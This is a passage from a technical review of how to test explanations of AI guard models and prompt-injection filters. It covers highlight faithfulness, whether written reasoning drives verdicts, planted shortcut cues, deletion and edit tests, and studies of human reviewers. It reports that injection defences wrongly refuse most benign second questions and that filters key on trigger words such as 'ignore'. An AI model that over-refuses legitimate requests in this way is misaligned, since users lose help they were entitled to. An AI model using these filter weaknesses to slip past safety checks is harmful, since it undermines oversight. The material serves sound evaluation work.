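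The word scores measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's choice of words, so they reflect plausibility rather than faithfulness. Islam and Surdeanu take them as evidence that LIME and SHAP are less effective than LEG, but of the three methods, only LEG was trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's choices. The agreement also depends on the data. The large model's word score was 76.9 when it was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on AEGIS2.0, but 38.1 when it was trained on ToxicChat and tested on WildGuardMix.

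### One encoder, two readings

The highlighted words may not be the ones behind the verdict, even though both outputs use the same vectors. A vector can hold many pieces of information, and each output can depend on a different one.

Suppose each word's vector records whether the word is dangerous in context and whether the prompt is a question. The word output might use only the information about danger, and the verdict output only the information about whether the prompt is a question. Given "How do I kill a person?", the guard would return "unsafe" and highlight "kill", so the highlight would seem to explain the verdict. But the guard would also block "How do I bake bread?" and allow "Tell me how to kill a person", while still highlighting "kill". LEG's loss compares each output only with its own labels, so it doesn't directly require the two outputs to agree.

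Islam and Surdeanu therefore tested whether the verdict depends on the highlighted words. They masked the words that LEG was most confident were unsafe and ran the guard again. The table gives the verdict's F1 for one run of the large model on each dataset.

| Dataset | Nothing masked | Top word | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
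| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

These drops show that the verdict depends on the highlighted words, so the two outputs aren't as separate as in the example. They are weaker evidence that the highlights explain this particular guard. Masking "kill" in "How do I kill a person?" removes the danger from the text, so any good classifier should change its verdict. Masking the words that GPT-4o-mini chose might lower F1 just as much. The test also doesn't include masking random words for comparison. On WildGuardMix, an F1 of 77.7 means that LEG still caught at least 63% of the unsafe prompts with its top three words masked, so the rest of the prompt was often enough for an unsafe verdict.

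### Does written reasoning decide the verdict?

Reasoning that a guard model produces before its verdict can affect that verdict. Na (2026) argues in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* that it rarely does, and that the model mostly justifies a verdict it has already formed.

Na trained the same models with and without reasoning on 127,465 examples, each containing a verdict and a written chain of reasoning. Reasoning barely changed the average F1 of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta (81.35 with it, 81.42 without), but lowered that of T5, another small model, from 80.02 to 72.97. Na also trained LeanGuard, an encoder with 395 million parameters, only on verdicts. It scored 82.90, compared with 82.05 for the smallest GuardReasoner, and needed about a hundredth of the computation. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared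 with 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

Three further measurements are supposed to show why the reasoning doesn't help:

- When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs.
- A probe trained on the guard's activations at the moment of the verdict gave about the same confidence, 0.67, when applied near the start of the reasoning.
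- In LeanGuard, a single direction in the activations separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.926.

The accuracy results are good evidence that a guard doesn't need written reasoning to do well on current benchmarks. They don't show that written reasoning has no effect on a guard's verdicts, because two guards can reach equally good verdicts in different ways. Na suggests that T5 did worse with reasoning because of exposure bias, where a model trained on correct text does worse when it has to continue from its own mistakes. If so, T5's reasoning did affect its verdicts.

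The resampling result also doesn't settle whether the verdict depends on the written reasoning. A guard that writes much the same argument each time should reach the same verdict whether or not it relies on that argument, just as someone who needs paper to work out 7 × 6 will still get 42 every time. To find out, a tester has to change the content of the reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

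The probe shows that information about the verdict is present early, but not that the verdict is fixed by then. If 0.67 is an average over many inputs, it could also stay the same while the values for some inputs rose and others fell.

The AUC is the least relevant of the three because LeanGuard never writes reasoning. Its verdict comes from a linear classifier, so training separates the two classes along some direction. A high AUC along one direction therefore mainly shows that LeanGuard is a decent classifier, and it can't show when a different model that does write reasoning settles on a verdict.

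### The case for reasoning guards

Na accepts that a readable rationale can be worth generating for people who audit decisions, even if it never changes a verdict. Na also expects reasoning to help with tasks harder than those in these benchmarks, such as applying a policy with several interacting rules or looking something up with a tool.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning can help even on ordinary benchmarks, although the reasoning that helped most was unreadable. Their guard, RealGuard, reasons by feeding its last internal vector back in as the next input a few times, without producing any text. They trained the GuardReasoner models further in different ways and measured the average F1 over three safety tasks.

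| Further training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 81.50 | 82.98 | 82.95 |
| Written reasoning | 82.04 | 82.78 | 83.61 |
| Unwritten reasoning (RealGuard) | 82.69 | 84.41 | 85.02 |

Written reasoning made little difference, which roughly agrees with Na. Unwritten reasoning beat training on verdicts alone by 1.2 to 2.1 points. These are single runs, but RealGuard's average varied by only about 0.2 points between random seeds, so the gain is probably real. But all of these models had already learned to reason in writing, so even the "verdicts only" models may have kept some benefit from that. The comparison suggests that extra computation before a verdict can help, but it doesn't show that written reasons are the actual reasons for the verdict.

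### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

A guard's written reasons can also be false, whether or not they affect its verdict. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in guards that classify memes, using datasets about COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and the LGBTQ+ community. They distinguished errors in describing the picture from errors in interpreting why it is harmful.

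The visual evidence score is the share of factual claims in the rationale that the image supports. A language model splits the rationale into small claims, and another model checks each one against the image. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored between 73% and 81% on the four datasets when it wrote its reasoning before its verdict. The version with 32 billion parameters scored slightly lower on all four.

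More accurate verdicts didn't always come with better descriptions. U-CoT+, which converts a meme to text and then reasons about the text, raised the smaller model's accuracy on the COVID-19 memes from 66.4% to 72.0% but lowered its visual evidence score from 73.3% to 63.9%.

The safety attribution score covers only rationales with no visual errors. It is 1 minus the average of three error rates: inventing a harm in a harmless meme, explaining away a real harm, and flagging a harmful meme for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues report the third as a score where higher is better, so subtracting that score from 100% gives the share of correct "harmful" verdicts that came with a wrong reason.

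| Model | COVID-19 | US politics | Misogyny | LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 14.3% | 27.1% | 16.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 21.6% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.5% | 35.6% | 18.3% | 40.9% |

A reason counts as wrong here if it differs from the dataset's annotation. The COVID-19 and political memes are annotated by type of target (an individual, an organisation, a community or society), and the LGBTQ+ memes by stance. Some of these disagreements are probably matters of opinion, but with rates this high, a correct verdict is still poor evidence that the accompanying reason is right.

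Neither score measures faithfulness, because an explanation can be factually wrong and still give the model's actual reason for its verdict. In one meme, a man holds a bottle of bleach under the words "Sir...it's time for your medicine". A guard model described the bottle as cough drops and called the meme harmless. The description was wrong, but it may well explain the mistake, and a developer who read it would know what to fix.

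Wang and colleagues then trained a guard by rewarding claims that the image supports. It got an extra reward if zooming in or cropping the image led to a better-supported rationale than a model without those tools produced. The visual evidence score rose to between 94% and 98%, and accuracy also improved. But the reward used essentially the same check as the test, so the guard may partly have learned to make claims that pass this check. The safety attribution score rose much less, by 0.2 to 10.1 points.

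### Explanations written by a second model

Nobody can read RealGuard's reasoning, so Liu and colleagues added an audit decoder, a separate 1-billion-parameter language model that writes an explanation when an auditor asks for one. The decoder receives the conversation and the internal vectors from the guard's reasoning. The largest RealGuard takes about 57 milliseconds to reach a verdict, and an explanation adds about 245 milliseconds.

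The decoder learned to imitate shortened versions of the rationales in the training data. Those rationales are arguments for the correct label, not records of what RealGuard computed. Training the decoder also didn't change the guard, so it couldn't make the guard's reasoning easier to explain.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, a larger language model, to judge the explanations. It rated 86.5% of them acceptable for the 3-billion-parameter guard and 87.7% for the 8-billion-parameter one. People who checked 386 explanations agreed with its ratings 94.8% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, particularly because the same model had also shortened the decoder's training rationales.

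But a decoder that saw only the conversation still wrote acceptable explanations 83.8% of the time. Most of the acceptable explanations therefore required only the ability to explain the conversation, which any competent language model could do without knowing anything about RealGuard. Giving the decoder RealGuard's internal vectors as well raised that rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. A decoder given only the vectors wrote acceptable explanations just 38% to 59% of the time.

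Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations need not be causally faithful, and they give an example of a fluent explanation that defends a wrong verdict. A more direct test of faithfulness would keep the conversation the same but give the decoder the guard's internal vectors from a conversation that received the opposite verdict. If the explanation stayed the same, it would not be describing the guard.

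### Changing the reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested written reasoning by replacing it. They gave 12 open reasoning models 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law. For each problem, they inserted a plausible but flawed argument for a different answer at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. They counted the reasoning as faithful only if it passed two tests:

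- *Consistency.* The reasoning and the answer must support the same conclusion, both with and without the inserted argument, unless the model explicitly explains why it changed its mind.
- *Influence.* The inserted argument must change the conclusion of either the reasoning or the answer.

The models failed at least one test in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they were inconsistent. For example, a model might generate an argument for one answer and then output another with no mention of the change. Accuracy did not reliably predict faithfulness.

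The influence test seems too strict in one respect. Under its formula, a model fails if it spots the planted flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, even though a careful reasoner should do this. This probably doesn't explain most of the 49.7%, since most failures came from inconsistency.

These were general models, but the test would be easy to adapt to a guard. Suppose a guard reasons that "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a program, and calls it safe. A tester could replace that reasoning with a claim that the user wants to kill a snake. If the guard continued from that claim and still returned "safe" without comment, its verdict would not depend on the reasons it displays. If the verdict changed, the tester would know that displayed reasoning can affect the verdict, but not that the original reasoning did. The tester must be able to edit the model's reasoning,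 which companies often prevent outsiders from doing.

### Changing the fact behind the reason

Another test changes the fact that the model's reasoning cites, rather than the reasoning itself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked open models to choose between short profiles and explain why they had rejected one. In one case, a model said it rejected a film because its profile "does not mention the director's death". When Rastogi added to the profile that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season in the same place didn't change its choice.

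In 25 of about 380 cases with three models, the model switched to the edited profile with the missing fact but not with the irrelevant sentence. The reverse happened in 7 cases. This suggests that the stated reasons had some influence on the choices. But the counts were 10 and 6 with three other models, and 32 and 15 when the first three models had six options instead of four. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The sentences with the missing fact also differed from the irrelevant ones in fluency, and the original effect weakened when Rastogi compared only the most closely matched pairs.

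The clearest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the missing fact. In the version with six options, the same irrelevant sentence changed 36 choices only when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had rejected by name, and 9 only when Rastogi added it to a profile the model hadn't mentioned. A tester who skipped these controls could easily mistake a reaction to any edit for a response to the missing fact. The results also depend on reading the answers correctly. An early version of Rastogi's software often recorded the option a model had just rejected as its choice, which would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

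The same method could test a guard that blocks a question about the lethal dose of a medicine with the explanation "the user gives no medical reason". A tester could add a medical reason to one copy of the prompt and an irrelevant sentence of the same length to another. If only the medical reason changed the verdict, the result would give the explanation some support. It would also reveal a weakness, because an attacker could falsely claim to be a nurse.

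## How should an explanation be tested before it is trusted?

Suppose a prompt-injection filter keeps blocking harmless prompts, and a heat map highlights the word "ignore" in many of them. Before the developers change the training data, they need evidence that the filter depends on the word. Five tests can provide that evidence, and each can expose a different kind of error.

| Test | Error it can expose | What it leaves open |
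|---|---|---|
| State the explanation as a prediction | The claim is too vague to be wrong | Whether the prediction is true |
| Plant a known cue in training data | The method misses such cues, or highlights them in models that don't use them | Whether it finds other kinds of cue |
| Randomise the weights | The highlights don't depend on what the classifier learned | Whether they describe what it learned correctly |
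| Delete the highlighted words | These words matter no more than random ones | Whether the score moved because the text became unnatural |
| Edit the word in data from another source | The score doesn't depend on the word there | Other words and other kinds of prompt |

Developers can test an explanation method once, by planting a cue and randomising the weights, and apply the results to many prompts. Deletion and controlled edits test a particular claim about a particular filter.

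### Turning the explanation into a prediction

An attribution of +0.4 for "ignore" is hard to prove wrong because it implies nothing definite about other prompts. A testable claim specifies the inputs, the change and the size of the effect. For example, the developers could predict that replacing "ignore" with a neutral synonym in harmless prompts will lower the filter's flag rate by at least 20 percentage points, while replacing a random word will make little difference. They should write the prediction down before running the filter, since they could easily adjust the claim to fit results they had already seen.

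Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this step. They showed a language model unlabelled training examples and asked it for surface patterns that might reveal the label. The model wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so the presence of a pattern can be checked without human judgment. They kept a pattern only if it predicted a label in one part of the training data and again in a separate part. The second check matters because, at the usual 5% significance level, about five of every 100 useless patterns would pass the first by chance, and few of those would pass again.

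A classifier may not use a pattern even if the pattern predicts the label. As a quick first check, Ravuru and Srivastava looked at examples that have the pattern but the opposite label. For the filter, these would be harmless prompts that contain "ignore". If the filter flags them no more often than other harmless prompts, the developers can probably drop the explanation without further tests. If it flags them more often, the cause may be the word or something else these prompts have in common, such as a discussion of computer security.

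### Planting a cue

Nobody knows which words a real guard model depends on, so there is no answer key for its heat maps. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made one by planting cues in the training data of text classifiers:

1. Take random examples from a real dataset, insert a made-up token, and set each label according to that token. Adding these examples makes the training set 20% larger.
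2. Train one model on the enlarged data and a twin on the original data.
3. Test both on new texts in which only the planted token determines the label.
4. Run an attribution method on the model trained with the cue, and count how many of its top-ranked tokens are planted ones.

The models trained with a cue got at least 99.7% of the new texts right, while the twins got 50%, which is no better than guessing. So the models had learned the cue, and no other words predicted the label. On ordinary test data, the models trained with a cue were on average at most 0.6 points less accurate than the twins, so a normal accuracy test would have missed the shortcut.

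The cue was a single token, a token that counted only if another was also present, or a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. One dataset consists of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For this dataset, the table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. A word's gradient has one number per embedding coordinate, and people turn it into a single score by taking either the gradient's length or the average of its numbers.

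| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients from zero vectors | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

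The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its length cut the score for finding a single planted token on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. LIME always found the single token but often missed part of a two-token cue. Bastings and colleagues think poor settings explain why another group, working on BERT at the same time, found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

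They recommend using the length of the gradient to find simple word cues in BERT. That advice is from 2021 and is based on one training run per model, so it may not hold for a guard model with billions of parameters. The procedure should still work, and the table is a good reason to repeat it for the filter and settings in question.

Bastings and colleagues used the twin only to check that the cue was necessary. Developers should also run the attribution method on the twin. If the method highlights the planted word there too, it can't distinguish a filter that relies on the word from one that doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues found this problem in tests using hospital tags on X-rays. An ordinary word is probably better than a made-up token for this comparison. The twin has never been trained on the made-up token, so the token's vector is arbitrary and might get a large attribution for that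 reason alone.

Strong cues may also make the test too easy. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticise earlier experiments for using only extreme cases. They instead planted actors' names in film reviews, pairing one name with positive reviews and another with negative ones, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. When 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews contained the names, swapping in the name paired with the opposite verdict lowered accuracy from 77% to 44%. When 1% contained them, the model misclassified every review with a swapped name.

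Names can affect the model even when they are unreliable clues. A name that appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy by 4 points. A real safety dataset could easily contain coincidences of that size. Developers can plant a cue at several strengths to learn how weak it has to be before their explanation method misses it.

### Randomising the weights

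A heat map could highlight "ignore" merely because the word is rare or comes early in the prompt. Developers can check this by giving the filter random weights and seeing whether the same words still stand out, which is the test that Guided Backprop failed on images. The comparison should include the signs of the attributions.

A control that takes less work is to compare the explanation with one that never uses the classifier. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used an edge detector as this kind of control for images. For a prompt filter, the control could be a fixed list of alarming words. If the heat maps highlight almost the same words as the list, they may still be correct, but the fact that they look sensible is not evidence that they are. The RealGuard decoder that received only the conversation showed that written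 explanations need such a control too.

### Deleting the highlighted words

If an explanation has found the right words, deleting them should change the score, and deleting everything else should not. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two measures. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original verdict on text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

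$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

An explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency, which, despite its name, measures how much the predicted probability drops when only the highlighted words remain.

The toy classifier gives "How do I kill a person?" a score of 0.8. If the explanation highlights "kill", deleting that word lowers the score to 0.1 and keeping only that word leaves it at 0.8, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 and sufficiency is 0. If the explanation highlights "person" instead, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 0.7. The other classifier gives 0.8 to any prompt containing "kill" or "murder". If a prompt contains both words and the explanation highlights only "kill", both measures are 0. The sufficiency score correctly shows that "kill" is enough for the verdict, and the comprehensiveness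 score correctly shows that the explanation has left something out.

On real classifiers, these numbers mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues deleted between 1% and 50% of the words in order of importance, averaged the results, and repeated this with the words in random order. The table gives results for film reviews and a fact-checking task.

| Ranking of words | Reviews, comprehensiveness | Reviews, sufficiency | Fact-checking, comprehensiveness | Fact-checking, sufficiency |
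|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention scored 0.037 on comprehensiveness, but a random ranking scored 0.034, so the result is little evidence in attention's favour. On the reviews, attention matched the words people had marked more closely than LIME did, but LIME did better on both measures of faithfulness. The test favours LIME, which chooses words by deleting words and recording the score, a process close to what the test measures. The random ranking is also easy to beat, since many of the words it deletes are "the" and "of". A fairer control for deleting "ignore" would be to delete other verbs.

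Deletion also creates text that nobody would write, and the score may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect in images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a uniform colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still contained most of the information needed, so most of the drop came from their unfamiliar appearance.

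*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a gentler deletion method by Zhao and Shan, which blanks out word vectors at random, sparing those with high attributions more often. This avoids a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words, but it still gives the model inputs that don't correspond to any real text.

### Retraining without the highlighted words

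Hooker and colleagues' solution was to delete the highlighted pixels from every training and test image, train a new network, and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with one trained after random deletion. On this test, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls retraining one of the more defensible tests because it controls for the unfamiliar inputs, but notes that each measurement requires a new model.

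Hooker and colleagues illustrate the benefits of retraining with an artificial dataset in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. They test a completely incorrect ranking that puts the other 12 first. Deleting those 12 without retraining quickly ruins the model's accuracy, which seems to support the bad ranking. With retraining, accuracy doesn't fall until the informative features are deleted. However, the retrained model may differ from the one that developers want to explain.

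However, all 16 features share a source of noise, so a model can use the 12 uninformative ones to subtract that noise from the other four, just as the collision predictor used a thermometer to correct its distance sensor. The original model's predictions can then depend on the 12 features, and deleting them without retraining correctly detects this. Retraining instead shows that a new model could predict well without them.

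Retraining is a poor test of why a filter blocked one prompt. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that retraining identifies which features matter for accuracy overall, not for any specific prediction. In that paper's experiment, removing the features ranked as important reduced accuracy about as much as removing the others. Either the attributions were bad or the remaining features could replace the removed ones, and the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

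A large drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than a small one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) stresses that the new model's accuracy depends on how much information about the label survives in the altered data. Deletion can even add such information. For example, if the heat maps tend to highlight the start of attacks and the end of harmless prompts, the position of the blanks will reveal the label.

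Retraining is most useful for questions about the training data or method. A developer who suspects that the training data make filters rely on the word "ignore" can delete the word everywhere, retrain, and count false alarms, as Kennedy and colleagues did with group names.

### Controlled edits on new data

To test the filter that is actually in use, developers can leave its weights alone and edit the prompts. A good edit changes the suspected feature, keeps the meaning, and produces a sentence that somebody might type. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o write such edits, used their line of code to confirm that the pattern was gone, and asked a different language model to confirm that the correct label was still the same. They then measured the change in the probability of the label y that the pattern predicts:

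$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

They concluded that the classifier relies on the pattern if the average Δp was clearly below zero. Comparing probabilities can reveal an effect that counting flags would miss, because a score can fall far without crossing the threshold.

The researchers tested this on classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the word "never" was present. Of ten patterns that predicted a label in this dataset, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, on six. Two models trained on the same data can therefore rely on different shortcuts, so counting patterns in the data can't show which ones a given model uses.

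The repairs that Ravuru and Srivastava built on these patterns give the results some independent support. They retrained part of each model on data balanced for the patterns, which raised accuracy by up to 12.6 points on a test set designed to defeat one of the shortcuts. On film reviews, where the edits had shown no reliance on any pattern, the same repair didn't help. However, a single edit usually removed several patterns at once, and each was credited with the change in score, so some of the nine patterns may not have contributed to it.

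Developers should test an explanation on prompts from a different source than the training data, since held-out prompts from the same source contain the same coincidental patterns. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. But a language model wrote the prompts around those words, and according to Shire and Kim, NotInject's creators warn that it may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts. Public collections and real traffic are useful second sources of prompts.

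### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. The developers collect 200 harmless prompts containing "ignore" from a public forum that was not used in the training data. The filter flags 80 of them. The developers then replace "ignore" with "skip" or "leave out", ask a colleague who doesn't know the scores to check that each sentence still sounds natural, and run the filter again.

| | Flagged after the edit | Not flagged after the edit | Total |
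|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Not flagged before | 2 | 118 | 120 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The edit removes 62 flags and creates 2, which leaves 20. The share of flagged prompts falls from 40% to 10%, or by 30 percentage points. Because each prompt appears both before and after the edit, the uncertainty depends on the prompts whose verdict changed. With b = 62 flags removed, c = 2 flags created and n = 200 prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

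$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 0.30 \pm 0.07$$

or about 23 to 37 points. This is above the 20 points that the developers predicted.

They also replace a random word in each of the original prompts, and 76 are still flagged. Editing a prompt therefore lowers the flag rate by only about 2 points, and the other 28 points of the drop come from replacing "ignore" in particular. Without this control, a filter that reacts to any small change would look as if it depended on "ignore".

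The table also shows that the word "ignore" is not enough to trigger a flag, because the filter let through 120 prompts that contained it. The filter still flagged 18 prompts after the word was removed, so it must react to something else in them. An explanation that attributes the flag to "ignore" would be right for the 62 prompts that were no longer flagged after the edit, but incomplete or wrong for those 18.

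The choice of synonym also matters. "Disregard" would have been a bad substitute for "ignore", because it had one of the highest weights among the security words in Shire and Kim's detector. If the filter had reacted to both words, the edit would have changed little, and the developers might have wrongly concluded that "ignore" didn't matter.

A shortcut can make a guard too lenient as well as cause false alarms. For example, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that guard models trained on data in which almost no refusals were labelled harmful learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety.

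### Position, trigger words and topic

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses harmless inputs to test three suspected shortcuts in defences against prompt injection. The evidence is much stronger for some shortcuts than for others.

To test the effect of trigger words, they ran five filters on ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless NotInject prompts with three trigger words each. They then removed the trigger words from the NotInject prompts and ran the filters again. The table shows the share of prompts each filter wrongly rejected.

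| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues state that inserting a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%. That number seems to come from comparing the first two columns, but those contain different prompts, and each prompt in the second column has three trigger words. The last two columns are a better test because they show the effect of removing the trigger words. For LakeraGuard, the gap between the two sets of prompts is 49 points, but removing the trigger words lowers the rate by only 11 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps the subject or style of the prompts. For Deepset, removing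 the words changed the verdict on about one prompt.

ProtectAIv2 is the clearest case of reliance on trigger words, with a drop of 30 points. *InjecGuard* had already suggested this in 2024, because the filter gave excessive attention to "ignore" in a harmless sentence that it flagged. Attention is weak evidence, but a direct test supports the same conclusion here.

To test the effect of position, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3 and Mistral, two open language models, prompts that each contained two unrelated exam questions. They tested the models with and without training to resist injected instructions. Without it, Llama 3 refused 0.5% of the first questions and 4% of the second from MMLU, a general knowledge test. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 6% of the first and 90% of the second. A different defence, SecAlign, produced a similar jump in Mistral, from 1.1% to 89.6%.

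This large effect shows that the defended models treat a second question very differently from a first. That may not be a mistake, because an instruction added after the real task looks like a prompt injection, and the defences may be doing roughly what their training rewarded. It is a mistake if the user wrote both questions, but the models may have had no way to distinguish this case from an injection.

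The evidence for a topic bias is weaker. Li and colleagues argue that exam questions are unlike the defences' training data, and they found that the defences lowered average accuracy on them, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. But they didn't include familiar topics for comparison, and these averages match the accuracies on the two-question prompts, so they include the effect of position. On MMLU, the defences lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points when a question came first and by 29 to 57 points when it came second. A topic bias alone should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both positions.

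*CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) provides better evidence that topic matters. It used the same method to generate harmless prompts with trigger words for six applications. Deepset wrongly flagged 17% of the prompts for a travel assistant and 100% of those for a Python assistant, while the first version of PromptGuard wrongly flagged 100% for travel and 24% for Python. The wording varied along with the topic, so the difference can't be attributed to topic alone. Even so, an edit test on travel prompts alone could give a very misleading picture of either filter.

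### When a test finds no failures

Suppose the developers fix the filter, run it on 300 new harmless prompts containing "ignore", and get no false alarms. If the true false alarm rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If a classifier blocks none of 300 harmless test prompts of one kind, the true rate of wrongful blocks could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When no test prompt is blocked, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. At a rate of 1%, the classifier would block 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless prompts of this kind.

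*Safety Reconstructed* introduces a guard model that had no false alarms on the 339 prompts in NotInject. The model's true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.9% on prompts written in the same way, and the result sets no limit on the rate for prompts from a public forum.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the developers made their 300 prompts by rewording ten originals 30 times each, the filter may treat all versions of an original alike. The result would then be closer to ten clean tests than to 300, and ten clean tests are consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about 26%.

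## Do explanations help people make better safety decisions?

Even a faithful explanation can make a person's decision worse. Suppose a reviewer checks prompts that the toy classifier let through, and one asks how to kill a witness in the process of a robbery. The score is 0.2, and the attribution correctly gives "kill" +0.4 and "process" −0.3. A reviewer who read only the prompt would block it at once, but one who looked at the numbers first might decide that "process" makes the request harmless.

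Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people the same model with and without an explanation. Explanations have helped in some experiments, mostly when people could check the explanation against information available to them. In others, explanations made people agree with the model more, even when it was wrong.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices, most with help from a linear model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same predictions, but only some also saw its weights.

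People who saw the weights of a model with two features became better at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary flats, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The model's prediction for a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see that figure corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's unusual layout.

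Two changes removed the difference. In one experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they heard about the model. In another, some people got a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Both changes would be easy to make in a review queue, but we can't assume the effect would be the same size as it was for laypeople pricing flats.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Many earlier studies found that explanations improved people's accuracy, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted in these studies. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with an explained model 75%, and the model alone 87%.

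Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test. Some workers saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews were highlights from LIME or an expert, and those for test questions were short arguments written by an expert.

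On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. Together they scored 89% when people saw only the model's confidence, and 88% when they saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer. Explanations did not significantly improve scores over showing confidence alone on any of the three tasks, even when an expert chose the highlights.

The averages hide two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and test questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. If a model is right with probability a, and explanations add g points of accuracy in those cases but cost h points in the others, the overall change is

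$$a\,g - (1-a)\,h$$

With a = 0.84, a gain of 2 points and a loss of 10 almost cancel out. The small net change is not reassuring if the 10-point loss comes from reviewers missing more dangerous prompts.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the model was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes.

### Phishing and security alerts

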